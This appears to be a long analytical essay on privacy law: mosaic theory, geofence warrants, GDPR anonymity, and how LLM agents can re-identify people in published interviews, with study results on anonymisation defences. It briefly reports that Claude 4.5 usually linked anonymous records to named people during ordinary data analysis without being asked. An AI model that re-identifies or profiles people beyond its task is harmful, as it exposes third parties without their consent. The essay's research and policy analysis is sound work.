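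In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI refuse a request for a person's rap sheet. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. Justice John Paul Stevens, whose opinion introduced the term "practical obscurity", wrote that if the summary had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it.

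The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so its ruling lets agencies withhold a compilation but does not stop anyone from making their own. Two justices thought the ruling too broad because it covered practically every private citizen's rap sheet. Harry Blackmun gave the example of a candidate for Congress with a recent conviction for tax fraud, whose record would be covered too.

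If practical obscurity depends only on the effort of finding records, it disappears once court files are online and an agent can read them in an afternoon. Stevens described the effort required in 1989, but he also noted that the FBI kept rap sheets until a person turned 80, long after most people would have forgotten what was in them. This suggests that he thought forgetting was worth protecting in itself.

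The EU Court of Justice protected a similar interest against a private company. In 1998 a Barcelona newspaper printed two notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the court held that people can have such links removed from the results for their name if the information is no longer relevant, unless the public has an overriding interest in it. The newspaper could keep the notices online because it had published them lawfully.

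The judges reasoned that searching for a name gives any user a structured overview of a person, combining facts the user could hardly have connected otherwise. But the remedy covers only searches for the name, and a 2019 ruling further limited it to the European versions of the search engine. An agent that knows a man's home town and rough age could directly search the newspaper's archive for debt notices.

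### Twenty-eight days of driving

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, including the police. Police generally need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The Amendment does not limit police conduct that is not a "search", so most of the argument is about what counts as one. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), searches have included intrusions on any expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

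In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper among goods in a suspect's car and used it to follow him from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. It added that different principles might apply if the police could one day watch any citizen around the clock.

*United States v. Maynard* (2010) tested that remark. Police had put a GPS tracker on a car used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, and recorded its movements for 28 days. The appeals court held that the tracking was a search even though each trip was public. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see one trip, but the chance that anyone would see a whole month of them is practically nil. A month of trips also reveals what single trips do not, such as whether someone goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is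 having an affair. Governments had used this mosaic theory to keep documents secret, and the court used it to limit police surveillance. The court did not say how many days would have been acceptable, or whether a month of watching by officers in person would also be a search.

The Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that the police had conducted a search, but for a different reason. Five justices relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito and three others thought the trespass irrelevant and objected to the length of the tracking. They reasoned that following a car for weeks had always been difficult and expensive, so people reasonably expected the police not to do it, at least for most crimes. Alito was sure that four weeks was too long but did not say where the limit was. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the trespass opinion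 and wrote separately that even short-term tracking can reveal a person's religion, politics and sex life.

Five justices were thus sympathetic to some version of the mosaic theory, though none of their opinions bound other courts. *A Shattered Looking Glass* (Gray and Citron, 2013) calls *Jones* a "landmark non-decision" and defines the theory as the view that a quantity of information can be private even if none of its parts is.

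### A week of phone records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five votes to four that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had made a phone company hand over records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, an average of 101 location points a day. The Court reasoned that a phone goes wherever its owner goes, including into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police trace the past movements of someone they had no reason to suspect at the time.

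To reach that result, the Court had to limit the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. It said that phone users do not share their location in any meaningful sense, because they can hardly live without a phone. The Court left open whether obtaining location records for a shorter period would also be a search, and how to treat ordinary security cameras or requests for every phone connected to one tower.

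Lower courts then disagreed about whether *Carpenter* required them to look at surveillance as a whole. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) examines this split using a database of decisions citing the case. Other courts avoided counting days by asking what kind of information the police had obtained. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (Wilson, 2021) surveys these rulings and finds that many courts took this approach. Wilson welcomed it because a rule about types of data is easier to apply than one about amounts.

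The results were uneven. In 2021 one federal appeals court ruled that neither about six hours of live phone tracking nor about 18 months of filming a man's house from utility poles was a search. In 2020 the highest court in Massachusetts accepted that using a wide enough network of number-plate readers would be a search, but held that using four readers on two bridges was not.

The ruling closest to linkage concerns aerial surveillance of Baltimore. A contractor's planes photographed about 90% of the city for up to twelve hours a day, and people appeared in the pictures only as dots. The city argued that the dots identified nobody. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the region held that using the pictures was a search, partly because the police could identify people by combining the images with other information, such as where a person's day began and ended.

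### Two hours near a bank

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone. Officers obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google had more than 500 million users of Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes. It searched all of these accounts for phones within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour and gave the police data on 19 users without naming them. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the area. The officers then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted of the robbery.

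The procedure re-identified people in three steps, shrinking the anonymity set from 19 to nine to three. Withholding the names until the end gave limited protection, because the records for three of the nine phones showed trips to places that included homes, and an officer can often look up who lives at an address.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that the police had conducted a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as one. At one reading every two minutes, two hours gives about 60 readings for one phone, compared with about 700 in a week of Carpenter's records.

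Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, answered that even a single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private. She also rejected the idea that a search requires a minimum amount of information. The recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes, and an officer who opens a front door a crack has searched the house even if he sees only a rug. Finally, the police had picked their two hours from a complete record of people's movements, so the short period did little to limit their power.

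The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid, because the warrant did not say how officers should choose among the phones. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In 2024, according to the campaign group EFF, another federal appeals court had held that the Fourth Amendment prohibits all geofence warrants. Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025, so it can no longer answer requests like this one.

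Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it narrow and incremental, while the legal scholar Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy (2026), thinks the Court is close to abandoning the third-party doctrine. Both descriptions are fair, because the holding covers only phone location records but Kagan's reasoning would apply to many other kinds of data. In dissent, Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He observed that card payments can show visits to a psychiatrist as clearly as a phone can, and the Court's older ruling on bank records still stands.

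### Which acts belong together?

The law professor Orin Kerr raised the main objections to the mosaic theory soon after *Jones*. His article *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) explains that courts had always judged each step of an investigation separately. To judge a sequence of steps together, they would need rules for deciding which steps to include.

Suppose the police film a man's front door for a week, collect three weeks of number-plate readings and follow him on foot for two afternoons. Kerr's first puzzle is how to judge duration and scale, including whether the week of film is already too long and whether days without surveillance count. The next is which techniques to include, since a court might group the camera with the plate readers but leave out the officers on foot. It is also unclear whether to add up the work of different officers or agencies. County detectives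 might have collected the film and federal agents the plate readings, without either knowing about the other. Remedies are difficult too, because a search that began as lawful surveillance has no obvious point after which the evidence becomes tainted.

Kerr also thought that people's expectations are a poor basis for regulating new technology, since most people know little about what the police can do and the technology keeps changing. He feared that a vague constitutional rule would discourage legislatures from writing clear statutes.

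In *The Right to Quantitative Privacy* (2013), Gray and Citron proposed judging the surveillance technology rather than how long the police use it. Courts would ask whether a tool makes broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible, considering how much it captures, how easily the police can use it on many people and what it costs. If it does, using it is a search from the first minute. Tracking a car with a GPS device would be a search, but having an officer follow it would not. Courts would no longer need to decide how long surveillance must last to become a search, and they would largely avoid deciding which observations to group together.

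In *When Enough is Enough* (2014), Steven Bellovin and three co-authors kept the idea of a threshold but tried to measure it. A program that learns from someone's past locations can predict other things about them, and its predictions improve with more data. Researchers could measure how accuracy rises with each additional day of data, and courts could draw the line where the accumulated data begin to reveal much more than the separate days do. An expert witness could then test the intuition in *Maynard* that the whole reveals more than its parts.

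Kerr's article already contained a response to both. He contrasted the mosaic theory with *Katz*, in which the Court made electronic eavesdropping a search however short it was. Gray and Citron's proposal follows that example by covering a technology from its first use. It avoids most of his objections because it gives up the mosaic theory's premise that a search depends on how much is collected. The measured threshold does not avoid them. An officer needs to know beforehand whether to get a warrant, but the threshold would depend on the program and the person, and would fall as programs improved.

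In *Chatrie* the justices used this kind of objection to extend privacy. In a footnote, the Court asks whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and again from 12:30 to 6:30, and whether state and federal investigators would each get their own six hours. It saw no good answer, so it refused to set a limit and treated obtaining any amount of data as a search. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. The ruling surprised Kerr. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he remarks that people may now have more constitutional privacy for what they do on their phones than for what they do at home.

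Aggregation still matters to the reasoning, however. Kagan objected to the government taking two hours of data because it could have taken everything. The relevant aggregate is now the whole database, and police intrude on it by taking any part.

### An agent that reads only public pages

Suppose a detective gives an agent a man's name and tells it to read only pages that anyone can open without an account. It finds his running club's results, a cousin's wedding photographs, a church newsletter and eight years of posts on a forum about home brewing. It concludes that he has left his wife, drinks too much and has changed his religion. No page contains any of this, and the agent has collected nothing that was not already published. The grounds on which judges and scholars have found searches would apply to it very differently:

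| Ground for calling it a search | Does it reach this agent? |
|---|---|
| Physical trespass (*Jones* majority) | No, the agent touches nothing that belongs to him |
| Property in the data (Justice Neil Gorsuch in *Chatrie*) | Hardly, since he published some of it and other people wrote the rest |
| Kind of record (*Carpenter* and *Chatrie*) | Not so far, since both concern phone records that the public cannot open |
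| Effort that people expect (Alito in *Jones*) | Arguably, while people still assume that the police lack the time |
| The whole reveals more (*Maynard*) | Yes, almost exactly |
| Power and cost of the technology (Gray and Citron) | Probably |
| Gain in predictions (Bellovin and co-authors) | Yes, after some number of pages that a court would have to determine |

The first three grounds have the most support from the current Court, but none is likely to cover the agent. *Maynard* fits best, but the Supreme Court affirmed its result on the narrower ground of trespass. *Chatrie* greatly increased the protection of phone records, but it may have helped the detective by weakening the argument that would protect people from a dossier of public facts. If the amount of information never turns an act into a search, and reading one public page is not a search, then reading five hundred is probably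 not one either.

A defence lawyer could reply that a court should assess the investigation as a whole rather than each page. Kerr's questions about which acts of surveillance to group together are much easier to answer with an agent, because the detective gave one instruction and received one document, and a log shows every page the agent opened in between. In an hour, and for a small fraction of an investigator's fee, the agent did what Justice Alito assumed in *Jones* that no police force would do for an ordinary crime.

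Protection that depends on how much effort people expect a search to take is unstable, though. Once everyone knows that such a dossier costs a few dollars, nobody can reasonably expect the police not to buy one. The Supreme Court's partial answer is to preserve the degree of privacy against the government that people had when the Amendment was adopted, whatever tools come later. That principle would help the man in the example if a court were willing to apply it to published facts.

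Courts have good reasons to hesitate before treating the gathering of public facts as an intrusion. Officers read public web pages every day, and requiring a warrant to look at a suspect's own website would be strange. Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking is a search when an officer could have followed Chatrie for the same two hours. The Court could answer that a phone also goes into private places. That distinction doesn't apply to a detective using a web agent, because every page is open to the public.

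Judging the technology is not enough either, because the same agent that compiles dossiers also checks train times. A workable rule would have to depend on the task, such as compiling a profile of a named person whom the police have no reason to suspect. Legislatures are better placed to write such a rule than judges, who see one case at a time. Lopez (2026) makes the same argument about geofence warrants in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*. She points out that Congress passed a detailed wiretap law in 1968, the year after *Katz*, and that Utah already generally requires a warrant for geofence data.

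Lopez also explains why court rulings help so few of the people police investigate. The main remedy for an illegal search is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, so a judge usually considers whether a search was legal only when the police have found something. The judge may consider only the defendant's privacy. Courts still admit the evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant, which is why Lopez expects Chatrie's conviction to stand. If police had an agent profile 500 people and charged one, the other 499 would probably never learn they had been profiled.

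A warrant requirement might not help them much either. Solove cites a study of warrant applications in which judges eventually approved 98% and spent a median of three minutes on each review.

### Data for sale

The police can also buy information instead of demanding it. Data brokers collect phone locations from apps and sell them to anyone who can pay. Lopez calls this an enormous loophole in *Chatrie*, because the government could buy what it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

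It is unclear whether the loophole is legal. The government argues that it buys the data on an open market from a willing seller, as any company may, and compels nobody. But the Supreme Court said that the police conduct a search when they access a person's location history, even if a company handed it over. That wording would cover a purchase, though the case concerned an order that Google had to obey, and the Court did not mention brokers. Senate Bill 4082, which has bipartisan support, would limit such purchases, but Lopez notes that recent federal attempts to regulate this kind of surveillance have failed.

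Data brokers also make it harder to separate public facts from protected ones. An agent might combine a church newsletter, which the police may read, with a purchased list of phones that were in the church on Sunday. If a court decided that buying the list was a search, it could exclude the list and probably the conclusions the agent drew from it. The agent's log would then be important evidence of which conclusions depended on the list.

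### Searches by private persons

The Fourth Amendment limits only the government, so it does not restrict the vet's former colleague, a suspicious employer or a private investigator who runs an agent, however much they find. It does apply when a private party acts for the police. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch treated Google's search through its own accounts as a government search because the police had compelled it. By the same logic, a company that runs an agent at a detective's request would be conducting a government search. A company that compiles profiles for its own business and later sells one to the police probably would not be.

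American state law lets people sue private parties who invade their privacy, but usually not for looking at what is already public. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued the carmaker for a campaign of harassment that included having him followed. New York's highest court held that watching someone in public could be unlawful if it was overzealous, for instance if a detective got close enough to see how much money he was withdrawing from the bank. Judge Charles Breitel went further in a separate opinion. He thought exhaustive "monitoring and cataloguing of acts normally disconnected and anonymous" might invade privacy even if each act was public. His view, which was not the majority's, applied the mosaic theory to private parties forty years before *Maynard*.

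European law reaches further because it also applies to private companies such as Google. An AI firm whose agent compiles a profile when given a name does much the same as the search engine in *Google Spain*, and more thoroughly, so a court could well give people a similar right against the firm. But EU data protection law does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who has an agent compile a dossier on a former partner and shows it to nobody may be breaking no privacy law in either place.

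## Is data still anonymous in law if an agent can re-identify it?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts companies such as Google only when the data they hold are personal. A company can use anonymous data without a legal basis and keep them indefinitely. As Rijo points out, it also does not have to give people access to them or delete them on request. Whether data are anonymous depends largely on how much effort it would take to identify someone, so an attack that takes less effort can turn a file into personal data even if the file has not changed.

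### The European test

The GDPR covers data about a person if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. Data can still be anonymous if there is some chance of identification, as long as that chance is insignificant in practice. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considers it insignificant if identifying the person is impossible or illegal, or would take disproportionate effort.

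The court set out those exceptions after Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued because federal government websites stored their visitors' internet addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed from time to time, so only the internet provider could tell whose they were. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016) held that such an address is personal data for a website operator that has "the legal means" to identify the visitor with the provider's information. SCL's *Breyer*, a commentary for technology lawyers, explains that the court pointed to the legal channels open to an operator after a cyberattack. The government had kept the logs because it feared such attacks. Data can therefore be personal because of information someone else holds, if there is a realistic way to get it.

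A 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, made it clearer that the answer depends on who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte under pseudonyms, and several people complained that they had not been told. The CJEU held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments could be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte, if Deloitte could not identify the commenters. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so it applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

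The court also held that opinions are closely linked to the people who express them. A firm without the key to the pseudonyms might still use an agent to match a comment to a shareholder's public complaints. Agents therefore narrow the difference between holders with and without the key, which the ruling made important, at least where the missing facts are on the open web.

### The state of the EU rules in late 2026

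The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, is replacing guidance from 2014. It adopted a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on 7 July. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the EDPB had apparently not published a final version by early December.

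According to the draft, agentic AI will probably cut the time and cost of known attacks. The EDPB adds that AI may also make it quicker to gather scattered public facts, which could significantly widen the means of identification that count in the legal test. It warns holders not to rely on an attacker's lack of motivation, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. That weakens the argument that the average person was never worth investigating. The EDPB allows holders to consider how far the value of an identification would offset its cost, but an attack that costs a few dollars can be worthwhile even if the identification has little value.

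Other people's ability to re-identify the data also counts. If a company could easily hire someone to identify the people in a file, the EDPB treats that as the company's own means of identifying them. If a company is reasonably likely to pass a file to someone who can identify the people in it, the file is personal data for both the company and the recipient.

The European Commission tried to change the definition of personal data. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, data would not necessarily have been personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, said this would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing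 definition. They also want new wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar (2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The existing test will therefore probably survive, though the new wording on identifiability could still affect how courts apply it.

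### One patient's interview

Suppose a hospital publishes 200 interviews with transplant patients about going back to work. One patient, a biologist, says that she missed a summer's fieldwork, that her team counts sea snails from drone photographs, that a colleague in Norway finished the analysis and that her head of department thinks her career is over. The hospital has deleted every name, place and date. An agent could still search for papers on counting snails by drone, find one with a Norwegian co-author and check its few other authors.

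Under the EU test, the hospital has to consider what anyone with internet access could do, because it has published the transcripts. In an earlier case cited by the EDPB, the CJEU judged a press release by what investigative journalists could work out from it, since journalists were its intended readers.

The EDPB's draft has three criteria for anonymity: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. A long interview nearly always fails on uniqueness, because no two people give the same one. It may still be anonymous, but the hospital must then check whether the record leads to a person, as the biologist's does through the paper.

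If an attack can identify even one person in a large file, the whole file is personal data unless the holder treats that person's record separately. The hospital could hardly do that without first running the attack itself to find out who is identifiable.

But an attack does not count if the attacker cannot tell which guesses are right. In the EDPB's example, someone estimates the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right but does not know whose. Strong agents remove this defence because, as Wen and Li found, the names they are most sure of are usually right.

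Cost is not much of a defence either. Li's agent cost $0.50 or less per attempt, so one pass through all 1,250 Anthropic interviews would cost at most $625, or about $15 for each of the 43 people Wen and Li matched. An investigator who charged $72 an hour and spent an hour on each interview would cost $90,000. Anthropic says it did not rely on anonymity, but a publisher that did could have called the effort disproportionate when only the investigator was available, and probably could not do so now.

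### The American routes for health data

American health privacy rules offer a hospital two ways to de-identify the same interview. One is Safe Harbor, which requires removing 18 kinds of detail, including the names of the patient, her relatives and her employer. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it may give the patient's age unless she is over 89. The biologist's transcript meets these requirements even though it mentions snails, drones and Norwegian colleagues, because the list doesn't include such details.

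The last entry does cover any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, and a strict reader could argue that her project is one. The health department's 2012 guidance gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as president of a state university. That job identifies the patient almost immediately, whereas the snail project identifies her only after a search.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Rijo's rural clinic with its one rare case fails this test even after removing everything on the list. But according to the 2012 guidance, knowing about published re-identification methods does not count as actual knowledge. A hospital could therefore read every study of re-identification by agents and still release the transcripts. If it ran an agent on them and found the biologist, it would have actual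 knowledge and could not release hers, which gives hospitals a reason not to test their data.

The other route requires an expert in statistical methods to document that the risk of identification is very small. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify people using reasonably available information, so the answer depends on effort, as in Europe. Rijo notes that this route costs more but preserves more of the data's value. No fixed number defines "very small", but Wen and Li's match rate for the Anthropic interviews was about 260 times the rate in the health department's own test of Safe Harbor records, and an expert who knew that could hardly approve similar transcripts for open publication.

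Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology changes. When a finding expires, the hospital can get new advice about future releases, but copies already released remain where they are. The federal rules also bind only health providers, insurers and their contractors, so they do not stop a stranger from downloading the transcripts and looking for the biologist.

### Rules about what people do

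Some laws forbid re-identification itself. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 2018 made it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified them. The Act has defences for journalism in the public interest and for people who test whether de-identification works. Testers must tell the regulator or the organisation, within 72 hours if feasible. Li's report to Anthropic the day after the release would have met that deadline. The offence probably does not protect a forum user who chose her own pseudonym, because no organisation de-identified her posts.

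California's general privacy law exempts information that nobody can reasonably use to infer anything about a particular consumer, provided the business takes reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly commits not to attempt it and binds recipients by contract. A separate provision, added in 2020, forbids any business or other person to re-identify, or try to re-identify, patient data that a holder has de-identified by either of the federal health routes. Exceptions include research and testing under contract. The stranger looking for the biologist could break this rule without having signed a contract.

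The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, or people connected with them access to large amounts of Americans' data. It applies even if the data are anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified or encrypted. It covers data on more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 devices for precise locations and 10,000 people for health or financial records. The rule bans selling such data to these buyers but allows employment, supplier and investment deals that meet security requirements.

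President Biden's 2024 order, which led to the rule, said that countries with access to large data sets can increasingly re-identify data that seem anonymous. The rule's threshold is the number of people a deal affects, which a company can count without estimating an attacker's abilities. But the rule excludes data that are already openly available, so it would not cover the hospital's interviews. The 200 patients are also far below the threshold.

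### Can anyone enforce a ban?

Re-identification leaves few traces. The attacker downloads a public file, and the agent's web searches look like anyone else's. A company that hosts the model may notice the misuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the surveillance projects on their services, but an attacker who runs a downloadable model privately leaves no record with an AI company. The biologist would learn about the search only if someone used the result, and even then her head of department could say that a colleague had told him.

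An agent can also link an anonymous record to a named person during ordinary data analysis, as Claude 4.5 usually did in Ko and colleagues' tests. An analyst who never asked for this has probably not re-identified anyone knowingly. Courts would have to decide whether it is reckless to give both tables to an agent known to do this.

Bans work better against organisations than against individuals. An insurer has auditors, internal emails and employees who might report it, and it has more to lose than a jealous former partner. The Justice Department's rule is also easier to enforce because it regulates commercial deals, which leave contracts and payment records.

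In Europe, the strength of a ban on re-identification can also affect whether data are anonymous. The CJEU disregards means of identification that the law prohibits, so in principle a ban could make otherwise identifiable data anonymous. The EDPB accepts this only where the ban restrains people in practice. Holders cannot rely on a ban if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break it, such as weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the penalties or earlier breaches in similar situations. The EDPB also does not treat a contractual promise as a legal prohibition. An offence that police can rarely detect therefore does little to make a published interview anonymous.

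### Does the test adapt by itself?

The argument for an effort-based test is that it needs no amendment when technology changes. In *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025), the law firm Kennedys suggests that, under the SRB ruling, data outside the definition of personal data today may fall within it as capabilities grow. The EDPB likewise says that anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and that the controller, meaning whoever decides how to use them, is then accountable for that use. A fixed list such as Safe Harbor's would need a new entry for every kind of clue that agents learn to use, and there is no limit to the kinds of clue free text can contain.

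The opposing argument is that a change in legal status does not recall copies already released. Because anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, the publisher never had to record who took copies. Many holders will also not notice the change. The legal test adapts over time, but under the EDPB's draft, those who cleared their data under the 2014 guidance are not expected to assess them again, and regular reassessment is only good practice.

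A researcher who downloaded the transplant interviews as anonymous text, and later notices that the patients can be re-identified, may now have health data without a legal basis for keeping them. The researcher would have to identify the patients to tell them, and the GDPR does not require a holder to do that just to comply with it.

The effort-based test protects people in future releases and in files held by organisations that regulators can find. The EDPB could extend that protection by making reassessment a duty in its final guidelines, but this would not reach copies with unknown holders. AOL withdrew its search logs within days of releasing them in 2006, after others had already copied them, and twenty years later Ko and colleagues could still give them to an agent.

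## Which defences work against an agent that searches and links?

Data holders have their best chance to protect people before they release anything, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. After release, protection depends on who can open the data, what AI companies let their models do and how much people reveal about themselves.

### Editing the text before release

Publishers of interviews and letters often use software that masks the names, places and organizations it detects. Wen and Li tested masking and several other edits on 143 of their AgentDoxx interviews, using twelve combinations of models and settings as attackers. They chose only interviews that at least one attacker had already solved, so the attackers' success rates start higher than in the full set.

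| Edit | Characters changed | Mean identification rate | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrasing the risky passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Removing the risky passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

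Attackers can pick the strongest model, so the last column shows the risk better than the mean does. After masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews, and Kimi K3 alone matched that rate. Masking does so little because a job, a project and a span of years can identify a person without a name. Paraphrasing mostly keeps those facts.

A model reviewed the attackers' searches and results and marked as risky the passages that had led them to the person. Wen and Li trained a small downloadable model to mark such passages without seeing an attack. It found only 52% of what the larger model had marked, so better training might improve the result.

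To add false details, a model with a list of facts about each person replaced those in the interview with plausible alternatives. This stopped all twelve attackers on 44 of the 143 interviews. In other interviews, several attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and kept their candidate. False details also cause harms that the share of changed characters doesn't measure. Anyone studying how professions use AI would draw wrong conclusions from a file with false professions, and an agent misled by a false detail may name an uninvolved person.

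### Anonymization guided by a simulated attacker

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) proposes using two models to anonymize a text. The attacker model tries to infer a list of personal details, such as age, location and occupation, and explains its reasoning. The other model then rewrites the passages that gave the details away. They repeat this until the attacker infers none of the details or they reach a set number of rounds.

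The method can catch clues that contain no name. In one example, a Reddit user mentions walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals where the user lived.

On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the details from the original text, 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial masking tool had edited it, and 41.6% after five rounds of the new method. Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 got the city right in 1.3% of cases and the country in 46.1%. Hiding the city matters more, because far more people share a country than a city. Each round cost less than $0.035 per comment, and human raters found the rewritten text much more readable than the masked text.

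The method mainly hides the kinds of detail on its list, and no standard list would include one as unusual as the transplant patient's sea snails. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *RAT-Bench* on generated texts about invented people with realistic American demographics. They counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier or a combination of details that fewer than five people were likely to share. When the list covered all 15 kinds of detail in the test, the attacker re-identified 2% of people whose details were stated plainly. With only five of the 15 on the list, it re-identified 44%, and with a general-purpose list from the masking tool Presidio, 56%. When the texts gave the details in slang or odd formats, the rates rose to 18%, 64% and 84%, respectively.

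Li and colleagues therefore had a model with web access draw up a separate list for each interview. Their system, AURA, masks the risky passages and writes several sets of replacements. It then picks the version that leaks least, breaking ties by how much meaning each version preserves. They tested it on the 53 Anthropic interviews in which they had found a match, using three web-searching models as attackers. To measure how useful the edited interviews remained, they paired facts about each speaker with things the speaker had said, and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a model could still recover.

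| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed instruction to a model | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One short instruction to a model | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with a list for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

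The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, several versions of the system. The attackers identified between 3 and 14 people when AURA used a fixed list of eight attributes, so most of the added protection came from tailoring the list. The last row shows in practice why differential privacy suits free text poorly.

AURA has the best result here, but the evidence is limited. An attacker that identifies none of 53 people could plausibly still have a true success rate as high as one in twenty. The attackers it was tested against were also weaker than the newest models in AgentDoxx, and AURA offers no mathematical guarantee against stronger ones.

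A hospital that used a commercial model for this would have to send it the unedited text. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls this a privacy paradox, because the provider would see what the hospital is trying to hide from others. Local models can largely avoid the problem. AURA worked about as well with downloadable Qwen models doing the rewriting, though a hosted model with web search still drew up their lists. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that moderately sized models can learn to anonymize text and criticize their own output, and that they then protect privacy better than Staab and colleagues' method does with leading commercial models.

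### A study that found clinical text safe

Other recent evidence on removing names is much more reassuring. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 programs that detect identifiers and replaced everything any of them flagged. This left one of 2,800 mentions of people's names in 400 German hospital discharge letters. In a newsletter post with the same title, Maier (2026) concluded that pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe" if enough detectors work together.

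Combining detectors makes sense because single ones can fail badly on unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained program that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. However, the combination also altered about 13% of the ordinary words in the letters and 38% of those in a collection of company emails. It missed identifiers other than names in 9.5% of the letters.

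Maier and colleagues tested three attacks, none of which used web search:

- **Frequency matching.** The attacker guesses that the most common replacement name stands for the most common real name, and so on down the list. With a public list of names, this recovered nobody.
- **Linkage between documents.** The attacker compares the words around each replaced name with those in other documents about known people. On the emails, the success rate fell from 72% to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. On the letters, the attack found only 2.7% even before any names were replaced.
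- **A shortlist.** A language model sees one replaced name and picks the person from ten candidates.

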